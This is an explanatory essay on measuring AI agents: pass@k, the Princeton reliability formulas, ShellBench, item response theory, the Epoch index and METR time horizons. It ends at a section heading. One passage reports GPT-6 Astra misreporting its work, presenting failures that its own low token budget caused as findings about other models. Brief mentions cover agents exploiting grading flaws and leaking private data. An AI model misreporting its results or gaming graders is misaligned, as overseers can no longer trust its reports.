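An invented example shows why the two sides can both be partly right. Suppose a problem requires ten decisions, and the base model makes each one correctly half the time. It solves the problem once in 1,024 attempts on average. If training raises its accuracy on each decision to 95%, the model solves the problem about 60% of the time, even though it has only become more dependable at steps it could already take.

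Suppose a longer problem requires forty such decisions. The base model would solve it about once in a trillion attempts, effectively never, while the trained model would solve it 13% of the time. Greater reliability on each step has given the model a new ability on the whole task. Whether reinforcement learning "adds ability" therefore depends partly on whether we mean steps or whole tasks, and on how long the tasks are. Training can also reduce coverage if it makes the model stop using an approach that a few problems need.

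The example also illustrates a warning from Milletarì and Kundu that pass@k "neither predicts nor bounds" what a model can achieve after training. Yue and colleagues treated the base model's pass@256 as an upper bound and found that the trained models' pass@1 fell more than 40 points short of it for every algorithm. But on the forty-decision problem, the trained model sometimes succeeds even though the base model's pass@256 is practically zero. A high pass@k also doesn't mean that training will help. Two problems can both have a pass@1024 of 64%, one because the model occasionally finds a valid method and the other because it occasionally guesses the right number. Rewarding the valid method may help with other problems, but rewarding the lucky guess teaches the model only one answer.

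Even one valid solution in a thousand attempts is strong evidence that the model has most of the necessary steps within its reach, because a long proof or a working program is so unlikely to arise by chance. Under Harding and Sharadin's definition, this isn't yet an ability to do the task, because the model would have to succeed reliably under some suitable conditions. It is a good reason to look for such conditions, and the effect of a single opening word shows that they can be simple. If the model succeeds reliably only after its weights are changed, the evaluator has shown what it can do with training, and still has to decide whether that counts as something it could already do. This decision matters most when assessing a model that others can download and train.

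## The Princeton study of whether reliability keeps pace with accuracy

Further training can make a model more dependable on the kind of problem it practises, but companies that buy access to a model also want to know whether each new release is more dependable at ordinary work. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested models released between March 2024 and May 2026 and found that accuracy, the average success rate, had risen a great deal, while reliability had risen only a little.

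The Princeton University team uses "reliability" to cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, not just repeated success on the same task. The team found these four concerns recurring in the engineering standards of aviation, nuclear power and other industries in which failures can kill people. American aviation rules, for example, require critical flight software to behave identically every time, call for sensor tests in extreme temperatures, and aim for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

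### A formula for each concern

Consistency is about whether repeated runs of the same task turn out alike. If p is the share of runs that succeed, a task's outcome consistency is

(2p − 1)².

A task's score is 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if half of them succeed. The model's score is the average over all tasks. Other measures in this group compare the actions an agent took, and the time and money it used, across runs.

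Robustness is about whether performance holds up when conditions change. For rewordings of the instructions, the score is

min(accuracy with reworded instructions / accuracy with the original ones, 1).

An agent whose accuracy falls from 60% to 48% scores 0.8.

Predictability is about whether an agent can tell when it has probably failed. After each task, the agent rates its confidence, c, that it succeeded. With y equal to 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the score is

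1 − the average of (c − y)².

An agent that fails after reporting 90% confidence scores 0.19 on that task, and one that fails after reporting 30% scores 0.91. Better calibration and better discrimination both raise the score. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks it rates at 80%, and it discriminates well if it gives its successes higher ratings than its failures. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and always reports 70% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help anyone decide which answers to check.

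Safety here covers only the harm an agent does in the course of legitimate work, such as refunding too much or skipping an identity check. The score is

1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations),

where severity is 0.25, 0.5 or 1.

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because the worst accidents are rare, and an average would hide them. They recommend treating safety as a separate requirement. The safety score can also hide severe accidents, since an agent gets 0.99 whether it commits minor violations on 4% of tasks or disastrous ones on 1%. Anyone who sets a limit should therefore look at frequency and severity separately.

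### Repeated runs, rewordings and injected faults

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. They planned to run every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. GPT-4o also wrote five rewordings of each task in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. In further runs, software made some of the agent's tools fail or changed the format of its data.

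Most models performed well despite faults and new formats, but rewordings caused large drops for several models on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents handle technical failures better than a change of wording. However, the fault test may have been easier than it sounds. The software injected a fault into 20% of calls, but in the paper's pseudocode it then retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. Only about a tenth of the faults, or 2% of all calls, would reach the agent.

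The rewordings also varied in difficulty. In one sample question, the agent has to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One rewording names Paris directly, which saves the agent two steps.

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but stayed flat or got worse on GAIA. On open-ended questions like GAIA's, a newer agent may estimate its overall success rate well but give little indication of which answers are wrong.

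### How much reliability improved

An early version of the study, which covered 14 models, gives the clearest yearly figures. According to causaLens' *What makes AI Agents Reliable?*, accuracy on GAIA rose by about 0.21 a year on a scale from 0 to 1, while reliability rose by 0.03. Readers later found a mistake in how that version calculated outcome consistency. The final paper still reports barely any improvement in reliability on GAIA, and moderate gains on τ-bench.

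The project also publishes its results on an online dashboard. AI Productivity reported from the dashboard that GPT-4 Turbo (2024) had an accuracy of 20% and a reliability of 75.7%, while Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) had 71.5% and 81.6%. Accuracy and reliability were closely correlated across the models (r = 0.95), but a large gain in accuracy came with a small gain in reliability.

Part of the sevenfold difference in yearly rates comes from the scales. A model that fails four tasks out of five already has a reliability of about 76%, so it has much less room to improve on reliability than on accuracy. Between GPT-4 Turbo and Claude Opus 4.5, accuracy closed 64% of its gap to a perfect score, and reliability closed 24% of its own. By this measure the difference is still clear, but it is far smaller than sevenfold.

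Calibration, robustness and safety generally improved with model size, but smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more from run to run because they have more ways to approach a task. They also found that agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time but in a different order. The test settings may have contributed to the variation, since reasoning models ran at their default settings and the others at temperature zero. Princeton University's *RFC AI Agent Security* uses these results to warn that organisations may unknowingly make their systems less reliable by upgrading to a more accurate model.

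### Consistent failure counts as consistency

Rabanser and colleagues describe their measures as independent of accuracy, but this is only partly true of outcome consistency. A model with any level of accuracy can get a perfect score by always solving some tasks and always failing the others. The lowest possible score, however, depends on accuracy. For a model with an average success rate of a, it is (2a − 1)², which is 0.36 at an accuracy of 20%, zero at 50%, and 0.36 again at 80%. A weak model can therefore lose consistency as it improves, simply because it now sometimes solves tasks it used to fail every time.

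Suppose an old model always solves two tasks out of ten and always fails the other eight. Its successor always solves six and solves the other four half the time. The new model is at least as good on every task, and users can depend on it for three times as many tasks, but outcome consistency falls from 1 to 0.6.

Something similar probably explains a real model's score. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku*, a dashboard page about a small Anthropic model from 2024, gives an accuracy of 20.5% on the airline tasks and an outcome consistency of 0.761. These figures fit three complete runs of the 26 tasks, with 16 successes in 78 attempts, but not five. If there were three runs, the model got the same result every time on 19 tasks, and it failed every time on at least 16 of those.

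The same model has a perfect score for robustness to rewording, which is easier to get when a model rarely succeeds in the first place. Its predictability score is only 0.38, because its stated confidence differed from its actual success rate by an average of 67 percentage points. Overall it scores 0.70 and ranks 14th of the 15 models, mainly because of its overconfidence.

A small number of runs also inflates outcome consistency. A task with a true success rate of 50% should score 0, but five runs can't split evenly, and any uneven split gives a positive score. If C is the score that unlimited runs would give, the expected score from n runs is

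C + (1 − C)/n.

With five runs, the 50% task scores 0.2 on average. When every model has five runs, this doesn't change their expected order, but it shrinks the differences between them by a fifth. With three runs, the task scores 0.33 on average, and correcting for this would lower Claude 3 Haiku's score from 0.761 to about 0.64.

Rabanser and colleagues have a good reason to give credit for consistent failure, since an airline that can recognise in advance which requests its agent will fail can send them to a person. But a high score could mean that the agent is consistently right or consistently wrong.

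The same doubt applies to the finding about smaller models. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that some models are more consistent on GAIA's hardest questions because they nearly always get them wrong. Small models may often be consistent for the same reason. Consistent failure wouldn't explain differences in the order of an agent's actions, but it could explain much of the pattern in outcomes.

### ShellBench

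*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, November 2026) is a much larger test that makes it possible to check this with newer models. It gave 12 models 100 everyday tasks based on real requests to AI assistants. In one, the agent has to choose a restaurant for a dinner. A saved web page lists one restaurant as open, but an email shows that it is closed that evening for a private party. The models worked in up to five scaffolds at three levels of reasoning effort and made three attempts at each combination, for a total of 53,100 runs.

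On average, 44.4% of attempts succeeded. Agents solved 61.2% of tasks at least once in three attempts and 28.2% all three times. GPT-6 Astra, the most accurate model, succeeded in 62.5% of attempts, and solved 75.1% of tasks at least once and 48.8% all three times. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*, described the last two figures as a fall in accuracy from 75% to 49% when the test was repeated, but both come from the same three attempts.

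Astra's three attempts at a task all had the same result 73.7% of the time, which gives an outcome consistency score of 0.77 under the Princeton formula. The published figures for GPT-6 Luna, the least accurate model, put its score between 0.73 and 0.86. Luna might therefore score higher than Astra, even though Astra solved nearly six times as many tasks on all three attempts.

Dividing the rate at which all three attempts succeeded by the success rate for single attempts shows how repeatable the successes were. The result is the chance that, if one attempt succeeded, the other two did as well.

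| Model | Single attempts that succeeded | Tasks solved on all three attempts | Chance that the other two also succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 48.8% | 78% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 44.8% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.0% | 29.4% | 63% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 35.4% | 19.4% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.1% | 7.5% | 36% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.8% | 8.5% | 45% |

Except for Luna, the more accurate models in the table also repeated their successes more often. A user who cares only about dependable success would conclude that reliability improves with accuracy. But the models were tested at the same time, so the comparison doesn't measure a trend over the years.

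Koc (2026), in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*, warns that the judge may have caused some of the variation between attempts. GPT-6.1 Sol, which was also one of the models tested, judged 90 of the 100 tasks. In a check of 40 unchanged pieces of work, automated judging gave six both a pass and a fail.

The grading was also strict, since an attempt had to meet every requirement. On the dinner task, the agent chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, but 331 attempts failed only because it didn't name the files behind its decision. When Koc and colleagues removed the requirements about naming sources and handling outdated information, Astra's success rate rose from 62.5% to 74.7%. A single pass mark combines an agent's reliability at choosing restaurants with its reliability at citing evidence, which can be much lower.

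ShellBench also supports the decision to report safety separately. Of the attempts that met every correctness requirement, 9.9% broke a safety requirement, for example by revealing a private calendar entry in a reply to a clinic.

### Will rising accuracy bring reliability with it?

Critics of the Princeton approach can argue that it measures a temporary problem. A model that solves every task is consistent, and it can correctly report complete confidence each time. High accuracy also limits inconsistency before it reaches 100%. If a model attempts each task three times, the attempts are independent, and its average success rate is a, it succeeds all three times on between a³ and a of the tasks. At an accuracy of 95%, that is between 86% and 95%, so separate tests of repeated success would add little.

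Rabanser and colleagues accept the argument for a perfect model but reply that agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep designing harder ones. At Astra's accuracy of 62.5%, the same formula allows anything from 24% to 62.5%. A single model can also be equally accurate in two scaffolds but more dependable in one. On ShellBench, Gemini 4 Carbon succeeded on about 54% of attempts in both the Claude Code and Pi scaffolds, but it solved 33.3% of tasks on all three attempts in Claude Code and 41.7% in Pi. The Princeton team used only one scaffold per benchmark, so their scores may also depend on that choice.

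It is hard to predict how soon rising accuracy will make models reliable. According to 4o4 AI, members of the Princeton team wrote in a blog post that a straight-line projection would take reliability to 100% in three years. They don't expect this, because they think each tenfold cut in unreliability will be as hard as the one before. Going from 99% to 99.9% would then take as much work as going from 90% to 99%. Two years of data from models well below 99% can't test this expectation.

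High accuracy on a benchmark also guarantees consistency only under that benchmark's conditions. A model could solve 95% or even all of the tasks as originally worded, but far fewer when customers phrase the same requests in their own way, so evaluators would still need to test rewordings.

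## Latent-trait models and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Success rates, pass^k and consistency scores all depend on the tasks used to measure them. If one model solves 73% of an easy test and another solves 27% of a hard one, we can't tell from the percentages alone which model is more capable. Schools have the same problem when students sit different exams. Psychologists usually solve it by treating ability as a latent trait, an unobserved quantity that they infer from a pattern of right and wrong answers. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* explains that AI researchers need such methods because a model's average accuracy reveals little about why it succeeds or how its abilities carry over to other tasks.

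### True scores

Psychometrics, the science of mental measurement, began with a simpler quantity. A student who scores 70 on a test might have scored 66 or 73 on another day. The student's true score is the average over endless imagined repetitions of the same test, and the rest is measurement error:

observed score = true score + error.

For a single question marked 1 or 0, the true score is the success probability.

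People remember questions, so nobody can repeat a test on them in this way. In their textbook *Statistical Theories of Mental Test Scores* (1968), Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick explained the idea with a thought experiment by the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld. A researcher asks a Mr Brown whether he favours the United Nations, erases his memory of the question, and asks again. Mr Brown is unsure of his opinion, so he sometimes says yes and sometimes no. After many rounds, the share of yes answers gives his true score.

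An evaluator can actually do this with a language model, because the weights stay fixed between sessions, so a new session normally starts with no trace of the last one. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Latency-Response Theory Model*, tested more than 80 open models on competition mathematics and sent every question separately so that no model had any memory of earlier questions. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, agree that repeated measurement is easier with models than with people, but warn that separate sessions don't guarantee independent results.

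A true score includes the faults of its test. If a grader always rejects the correct answer 96.12, the model's true score on that question is zero, and repeating the question will not correct it. A true score is therefore a precise version of performance and can be far below the model's capability.

Psychometricians also use "reliability" for a property of the test: the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences in true scores. Suppose three models have a 40%, 50% and 60% chance of solving each of 500 questions. Chance would move each model's total by only about two percentage points, so the test would nearly always rank the three correctly. Its psychometric reliability would be about 93%, even though no user could depend on any of the models to solve any given question.

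### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Item response theory gives separate numbers to test-takers and to questions. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest version in 1960. If θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty, then

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

Ability and difficulty are measured on the same scale, and the chance of a right answer is 50% when they are equal. A model with an ability of 1 has an 88% chance on a question of difficulty −1 and a 73% chance on one of difficulty 0.

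The two-parameter model adds a number a, the question's discrimination, which controls how sharply the chance of success rises with ability:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

If a question has difficulty 0 and discrimination 3, models with abilities of −1 and 1 have 5% and 95% chances of answering it correctly, so the question separates them well. If the discrimination is 0.3, the chances are 43% and 57%, and the result hardly helps to tell the models apart. Right answers to discriminating questions therefore count for more in the two-parameter model, whereas only the number of right answers matters in the Rasch model.

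The shared scale lets us compare models that took different tests. Suppose a third model took both tests from the opening example and solved 88% of the easy one and 50% of the hard one. Assume for simplicity that the questions within each test are equally difficult and that the Rasch model holds. The third model is then 2 units above the difficulty of the easy test and level with that of the hard test, so the hard test is 2 units harder. The model that solved 73% of the easy test is 1 unit above that test's difficulty. The model that solved 27% of the hard test is 1 unit below that test's difficulty, which is also 1 unit above the easy test's, so the two models are equally able despite their different scores.

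### Two meanings of a 50% chance

In *On the Sampling Theory Foundations of Item Response Theory Models* (1990), the statistician Paul Holland pointed out that a predicted 50% probability of a correct answer can mean two things. It may describe chance within one test-taker who, like Mr Brown, would answer correctly in half of all repetitions. Or it may describe a group of test-takers with the same ability, half of whom always get the question right and half of whom always get it wrong. Holland preferred the group reading, which doesn't require randomness within a person.

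The difference affects whether a user gains anything by retrying a failed task. A second attempt may well succeed if the 50% chance applies to each attempt by the same model, but retrying is useless if the model belongs to the half of models that always fail.

A test with one attempt per question can't separate the two readings. Suppose a hundred models of equal ability each try a question once. About fifty succeed if every model has a 50% chance of success, and about fifty succeed if the models come from a population in which half always succeed and half always fail. Let P be one model's success probability on the question, and let μ be the average of P over all models of that ability. The chance that a randomly chosen model succeeds on one attempt is μ, however widely P varies. Testing more models or adding questions doesn't help, as long as the difference between a model's P and μ on one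 question is unrelated to that difference on other questions.

A second attempt does help. The chance that both attempts succeed is the average of P², which equals

μ² + V,

where V is the variance of P between models of equal ability. With μ at 50%, coin-flipping models have a V of zero and succeed twice 25% of the time. If half the models always succeed, V is 0.25 and the figure is 50%. Language models usually fall somewhere between, because they do draw their words at random but give some answers a probability close to 0 or 1.

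This check requires questions whose predicted chance of success isn't close to 0% or 100%. When the fitted curve predicts a 98% or a 2% chance, both readings imply that repeated attempts will nearly always agree. GPT-6 Astra got the same result in all 20 attempts on most Thinkingbox tasks, but this could simply mean that those tasks were very easy or very hard for it. However, Kimi-K3 had nearly the same average and solved most of the tasks that Astra never solved. In a Rasch model, two test-takers with equal averages on the same tasks have the same ability and the same predicted chance on every task. The two models' results don't fit that prediction, so at least some of the variation must come from lasting differences between models, as the group reading implies.

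### Does the trait have to exist?

Epoch and other evaluators who fit these curves always obtain a number for ability, whether or not anything in the language model corresponds to it. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003), the psychologist Denny Borsboom and two colleagues argued that the mathematics makes sense only if the trait is real. The formula predicts answers from ability, so it treats differences in ability as a cause of differences in scores. Psychometricians also say that they estimate ability with error, and an estimate of ability can be wrong only if the ability exists.

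An index can summarise its parts and even predict outcomes without being a common cause of those parts. For example, social scientists combine income, education and occupation into socioeconomic status. A pay rise increases a person's socioeconomic status without being caused by it.

Borsboom's team added that a trait can explain differences between people without describing a process inside any one person. Similarly, a general ability could explain why one language model outscores another on most tests, even if neither model contains a single mechanism that produces all its answers.

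If a common cause lies behind a model's benchmark results, a high score is a reason to expect good results on new kinds of work. Otherwise, the score only summarises the benchmarks, and that expectation needs separate evidence.

### How Epoch calculates its index

The best-known latent-trait measure of language models is the Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research group Epoch AI. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the index combines scores from 41 benchmarks and uses models tested on several of them to determine which benchmarks are harder, as in the example with the third model. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which Google DeepMind funded and some of its safety researchers co-wrote. The paper also uses the scale to forecast capabilities and to look for sudden accelerations in progress.

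Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula. If C is a model's capability, D a benchmark's difficulty and α the benchmark's slope, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

This is the two-parameter curve applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. Epoch enters a model's score on the entire benchmark, as a number between 0 and 1, instead of a right or wrong answer.

The software estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. It starts with almost no assumptions about C and D and searches for combinations that make the observed scores likely. Real scores scatter around the curve, and Epoch assumes that they scatter most in the middle. For example, if a benchmark's scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points when the expected score is 50%, the formula gives a standard deviation of 6 points when the expected score is 90%. The estimation produces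 a range of plausible capability values for each model, and Epoch publishes the average and a 90% interval.

A score near 0% or 100% carries little information because it shows only that the model's capability is far below or far above the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch therefore includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90% after being adjusted to be comparable across benchmarks.

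The fit alone does not determine the scale. Adding ten to every capability and difficulty does not change the predictions, nor does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (2025) at 150. Zero has no special meaning, and Epoch AI notes that there is no maximum.

A number on the index does predict benchmark scores. Two benchmarks in Epoch's example have the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, which sets unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174. The formula then yields these expected results:

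| Index score | Expected on WeirdML | Expected on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 130 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 23% | 4% |
| 150 (GPT-5) | 59% | 72% |
| 174 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 91% | over 99% |

A gain of ten index points multiplies the odds of success by about 2 on WeirdML and by about 8 on ARC-AGI. Each multiplier is the same at every point on the scale, but the success rate rises much less when it is already near 100%.

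Epoch calculates the index from average scores alone, so the index doesn't show how consistently a model succeeds across repeated attempts. An evaluator who needs to know that has to use the results of the individual attempts.

A single number also hides differences between fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts Astra ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 to 164. Epoch also calculates separate indices for mathematics, where Astra set a record of 170, and software engineering, where it trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its field.

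Another reason to be cautious about small leads is that Epoch refits the index as new results come in, which can change a model's score even if the model stays the same. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief* of 23 October, gave Fable 5.1 a score of 166, two points more than in Lee's comparison.

### A tie on the index and a gap at work

In psychology, a test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. One way to check is to compare test results with an outside measure. Exam designers might track how students later do in their jobs, and Epoch did something similar by giving AI models its own employees' work.

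*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the first round, from October. Six models attempted 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research. Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to its staff and recorded the share that each model met. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand over the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each. Hong and colleagues count 65% as a failure, because a manager would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

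In one of these tasks, Astra ran an experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about those models' capabilities, although its own test setup had caused them.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports on the successors to these models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. The two roughly tied at the top of the index, but on work tasks Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre.

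The simplest reading is that the work test measures something the index doesn't. Most benchmarks contain tasks that software can grade, whereas Epoch's employees also have to judge which findings matter. Hong found the models weak at this kind of judgment. They tended to settle for their first attempt and preferred their own output to better human work.

The size of the gap is less certain. If the difference between two models had a standard deviation of 30 points across tasks, its average over 11 tasks would have a standard error of 9 points, and two equal models would differ by at least 17 points about once in seventeen comparisons. A small difference in capability can also produce a large difference in score. Moving from 65% to 82% multiplies the odds of success by about 2.5, which would take four index points on a benchmark as steep as ARC-AGI and eleven on one as shallow as WeirdML.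 If Epoch's work tasks are as steep as ARC-AGI, two models with nearly equal index scores could differ by 17 points on them.

The work test also changes as models improve. Epoch removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Removing such tasks is sensible for a test of what models can't yet do, but the average score on the remaining tasks then understates how much of Epoch's work models can take over.

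### Too few models and leaked questions

Exam boards can try out a question on thousands of students, but AI researchers have only tens or hundreds of models. Takayama and Shimizu stress that asking one model the same question a thousand times doesn't replace asking a thousand different models. Repetition reduces the noise in that model's result, but researchers have to test other models to learn how hard the question is for models in general.

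Even if the evaluator knew every test-taker's ability exactly and each had a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, the standard error of the question's difficulty in the Rasch model would be roughly 2/√N, where N is the number of test-takers. A predicted 50% chance of a correct answer would then have a margin of error of about 3 percentage points with 1,000 students and about 15 points with 41 models. Many models also share an ancestor or training data, so they add less information than the same number of independent test-takers.

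The shortage is worse for researchers who want to measure many abilities at once. *Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong et al., 2026) divided mathematics into 35 abilities and estimated all of them for 41 models. Language models labelled each question with the abilities it required, and experts checked part of this work. The estimates predicted results on unseen questions fairly well. Given one question that a model answered correctly and one that it answered incorrectly, the method predicted a higher chance of success on the first between 77% and 89% of the time. But the estimates were unstable for abilities with fewer than ten questions.

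Zhang and colleagues also found that estimates of a model's abilities tended to agree across benchmarks, with a median correlation of 0.66. This doesn't establish that the abilities are distinct, because models that were better at all mathematics would rank near the top on each of the 35 estimates from every benchmark.

Leaked questions also distort the fit. When a weak model has memorised the answer to a hard question, the question looks easier than it is. If someone posted a question online last year and only recent models have seen it, the question appears to separate strong models from weak ones very sharply, because recent models also tend to be more capable. The two-parameter model then gives the question a high discrimination and extra weight, even though it actually tests when the developer collected the training data.

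In his Oxford thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) expects that using many separate benchmarks will reduce such problems, since their individual faults should average out. Averaging works for unrelated faults, such as a wrong answer key in one benchmark. But leaks affect many public benchmarks at once and push scores in the same direction, so averaging leaves most of that error.

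### Do human tests measure the same thing in models?

A test that measures a trait well in people can measure something else in a language model. Before comparing two groups, psychometricians require measurement invariance, which here means that each question should be equally hard for people and models of equal ability. Questions about rhyme can fail this requirement because people can hear the words and models can't.

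An evaluator can test for this by matching people and models by their scores on the rest of the exam, then comparing their success on one question. If matched people succeed 90% of the time and matched models 40%, the question is harder for models than for people with similar scores. Removing a few such questions may make the comparison valid. If there are many, a shared ability score has no clear meaning, and a high mark on a medical exam can't imply the same things about a model as about a doctor.

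Takayama and Shimizu show that comparisons can go wrong even among models. They combined results on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, from two public leaderboards with different testing procedures. The estimated abilities shifted systematically between the two leaderboards, so they depended partly on how the models were tested.

### Ability or size?

Kearns raises a different doubt about general ability. Children with larger feet know more words because older children have both larger feet and larger vocabularies. A statistician who analysed only shoe sizes and vocabulary scores would find a strong common factor and might mistake it for an underlying ability. Model size could have the same effect as age. Models with more parameters score higher on almost every test, so their scores are correlated even if the tests require unrelated skills.

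Kearns compared two existing methods that he thinks make this mistake. Latent factor models, which psychologists use to study human abilities, explain scores with a few hidden traits plus measurement error. They leave out model size, so their main factor is largely a proxy for size. Observational scaling laws, from computer science, compress many benchmark scores into a few numbers and use these to predict results on other tasks. They ignore measurement error, so they treat chance variation in the scores as capability.

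His own method combines the two by assuming that size influences several capabilities, which produce the benchmark scores with some error. He fitted all three methods to results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. After accounting for complexity, his model fitted the data better than the latent factor model, and the dominant size-like factor disappeared. It also predicted results on benchmarks outside the fitted set better than the scaling-law method did. The predictions are the stronger evidence, because a model can match the scores it was fitted to without identifying the right causes.

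The result is compatible with a real general ability. Larger models may be better at nearly everything, and Borsboom's requirement allows size to cause an ability that in turn causes the scores. But an evaluator who wants to know what a model can do beyond what its size would suggest needs a method that separates ability from size. The Epoch index can't do this because Epoch deliberately uses only benchmark scores. Kearns's method would be hard to apply to the leading commercial models because developers seldom publish the models' sizes.

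### Getting more from each answer

Because so few models are available, researchers have tried to get more information from each response. Xu and colleagues used the length of a model's written reasoning, much as psychologists use the time a student takes to answer. On all four of their mathematics benchmarks, more capable models tended to write more before answering. Adding this pattern to the two-parameter model made the ability estimates more precise and changed the ranking. However, a model that writes at length for no benefit also gets a somewhat higher estimate, because other models that write at length tend to be good at mathematics.

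Takayama and Shimizu used a fractional-response model, which scores a language model by the probability it assigns to the correct option in a multiple-choice test. Suppose two language models both pick the right answer, one with a probability of 95% and the other with 26%, just ahead of three wrong options. An ordinary test marks both as 1. The fractional-response model records 0.95 and 0.26 and fits the usual two-parameter curve to them. It uses right-or-wrong scores for language models whose probabilities aren't available, and places them on the same scale as the others.

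In simulations, adding models with known answer probabilities improved the estimates of question difficulty more than adding the same number of models with only right-or-wrong answers. When the answer probabilities were already precise, adding noisier right-or-wrong results and giving them the same weight could make the estimates worse.

Answer probabilities also help distinguish Holland's two readings. Suppose a hundred equally able models have a predicted 50% chance of answering a question correctly. If each gives the correct option a probability of about 50%, the prediction describes every model. If half give it nearly 100% and half nearly zero, the prediction describes only the group. An evaluator can tell these cases apart from the probabilities after asking each model once, provided the software draws answers according to them.

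The simulations assumed the coin-flip reading, since they drew each repeated answer independently using the probability the curve predicted. If real models have lasting strengths and weaknesses on particular questions, repeating a question will improve the ability estimates less than it did in the simulations. The method also requires that the probability of an option match, on average, how often the model would give that answer in the ordinary test. This is doubtful for models that reason before they answer, because their first guess may differ from their conclusion. An agent that spends an hour working through files and commands has no single answer probability, so the evaluator has to run the task again.

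## METR's time horizons at 50% and 80% success

An Epoch score has no unit, so it doesn't show how large a job a model can finish. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI agents, instead measures ability in human working time. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, timed on human experts, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. Its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which METR predicts it will succeed 80% of the time. The 50% horizon can look like a measure of capability and the 80% horizon like a measure of reliability.

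METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the approach. Agents often seemed to have the skills for each step of a job but to struggle with carrying out many steps in sequence, which suggested they would fail more often on longer tasks. The time a task took human experts strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it.

### From timed tasks to a curve

In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. They take a person anywhere from about a second to more than 20 hours.

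METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures the length of its tasks. It hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and asks them to work as fast as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For tasks without a usable human time, METR relies mainly on expert estimates. The professionals usually know nothing about the project beforehand, so METR compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new hire, not by someone who knows the code. The length refers only to human working time, and agents usually finish several times faster.

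The language model then attempts every task, typically eight times according to a March 2026 METR note, and each attempt passes or fails. Reviewers look for attempts that exploited a flaw in the grading and check that the token budget was large enough, because a horizon can grow with the budget.

METR fits a curve to each model's results. If t is the task's length in human time, h is the model's 50% horizon and β is the slope of the curve, then

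P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

This is the two-parameter curve from item response theory, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty and a slope for each language model instead of each question. Software finds the h and β that make the observed results most likely. Each task in a family of n similar tasks gets a weight of 1/√n, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

Solving the formula for the length at which the model succeeds at a rate p gives

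horizon at p = h(1/p − 1)^(1/β).

At 50% the bracket equals 1, and the horizon is simply h. At 80% the bracket equals 0.25. If h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, the 80% horizon is 12 × 0.25^(1/0.6), or about 1.2 hours. A steeper curve gives a very different result from the same h:

| Success rate | Horizon if β = 0.6 | Horizon if β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| 80% | 1.2 hours | 3.8 hours |
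| 99% | 20 seconds | 16 minutes |

METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Estimating them would require many more very short tasks, which are hard to design and hard to time people on, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

### What a 50% chance hides

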